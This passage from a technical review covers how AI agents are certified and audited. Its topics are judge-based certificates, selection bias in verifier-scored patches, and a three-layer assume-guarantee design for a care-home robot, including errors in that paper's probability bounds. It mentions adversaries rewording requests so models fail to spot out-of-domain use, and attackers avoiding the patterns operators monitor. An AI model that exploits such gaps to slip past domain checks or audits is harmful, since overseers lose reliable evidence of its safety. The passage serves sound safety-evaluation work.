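Gan and colleagues' own certificate resamples whole tasks. It stayed within its error limits in their simulations and in tests on separate tasks, but it relies on an approximation that improves with the number of tasks. With a 10% error limit, it let a small judge mark 30% of tool-use runs and 59% of web runs as failures without human review. Such a judge would save little work in auditing a reliable agent, because nearly all the runs would be successes and people would still have to read every run the judge didn't reject.

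Test cases can also be unrepresentative because the system selects its own outputs. Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, analyse this for models that screen candidate materials or designs. Suppose a coding agent writes 50 patches and submits the one its verifier scores highest, and the verifier badly overrates 1% of patches. An audit of random patches finds a 1% error rate. But 39% of batches contain at least one overrated patch, and the agent submits that patch if it scores highest.

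Ma and Zhao's remedy is to let the system select candidates and then check only those, as an end-to-end audit does automatically. Across 432 fitted models, the results of such audits had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.99 with performance in use, while the correlation for R², a standard measure of predictive accuracy, fell as low as 0.33. Submitted outputs that score much higher than the audited ones did are a practical warning sign.

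The error rate is less relevant when the system faces an adversary. A system that fails on 1% of tasks satisfies a 1% limit, but an attacker who tries tasks at random has an even chance of finding a failure within 69 attempts, and can then repeat it. Attackers who know what to look for need fewer attempts. In one study cited by a position paper on agent safety, language models failed to recognise 12% of requests outside their permitted domain, and 71% once an adversary had reworded them. Operators may notice many similar requests from one account, or failures that cluster around one kind of input, but a careful attacker can avoid both patterns, so a random audit provides little evidence about security.

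### Assume-guarantee contracts for agents

The position paper *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a structure for certifying agents that act in the world. In an assume-guarantee contract, a component guarantees a property of its output if its input satisfies an assumption. Here each guarantee holds with a stated probability, and each layer's guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption. The running example is a robot that visits residents in a care home.

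| Layer | When it checks | What it certifies | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Before the robot observes anything | The plan fits the request, the rules and the user's authority | Rejects a visit during rest hours |
| Operational | After sensing, before acting | Current conditions are among those the system is certified for | Blocks a room where a clinical procedure is under way |
| Functional | Continuously while acting | Movements stay within physical limits | Stops when a resident enters the corridor |

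Bensalem and colleagues argue that no design with fewer than three layers can work, because the three checks need information that becomes available at different times. Nobody can verify that a room is free before sensing it, or that a movement is safe before it begins. This is a good reason to check at three points in time. But the claim that three layers are necessary is partly a matter of definition, because a single component that makes all three checks in turn counts as three layers with hidden boundaries. Explicit boundaries still make each check easier to audit.

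The system is safe if all three guarantees hold. In the paper's illustration, the layers succeed 95%, 90% and 92% of the time, so by the union bound all three succeed at least 77% of the time. The chain rule gives a higher figure. If the operational layer succeeds on 94% of the plans that the user layer handled correctly, and the functional layer succeeds on 96% of the cases that both other layers handled correctly, the system is safe 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 = 85.7% of the time.

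One of the paper's other bounds is wrong because it adds the overlap of every pair of layers to the 77%, the error Li identifies for chains of three or more components. With overlaps of 2% per pair, the lower bound is 83.0%, which is higher than the exact figure of 82.6% from the same inputs. The illustration is also inconsistent, because the conditional rate of 94% implies that the user and operational layers fail together 4.3% of the time, not 2%.

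Bensalem and colleagues openly admit that the probabilities are hard to obtain, and they describe the bounds as a target for certification, not as certificates ready for use. They give several reasons:

- Each step of an agent's run depends on earlier steps, so steps are not independent examples.
- If several layers use the same language model, one weakness can make them all fail together, and using different models helps only partly.
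- Confidence intervals widen as the developer combines more layers.
- Replacing the model means estimating every probability again from new runs.

If the developer audits whole runs on independently drawn tasks, the first two problems are smaller than the paper suggests, for the same reason that run-level calibration works. With a label for each layer, the developer can estimate the chain-rule factors as fractions of runs. For example, among runs with a correct user layer, the 94% is the share in which the operational layer also succeeded. These counts already reflect shared weaknesses.

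But a developer with those labels can count unsafe runs directly and get a tighter limit, so the layers are more useful for finding the cause of failures than for bounding their rate. Whole-run audits don't help with a robot that works continuously in one building, where there may be no independent runs to count. The proposal also doesn't yet cover systems of several agents, where one agent's message can mislead another without breaking any layer's rules.
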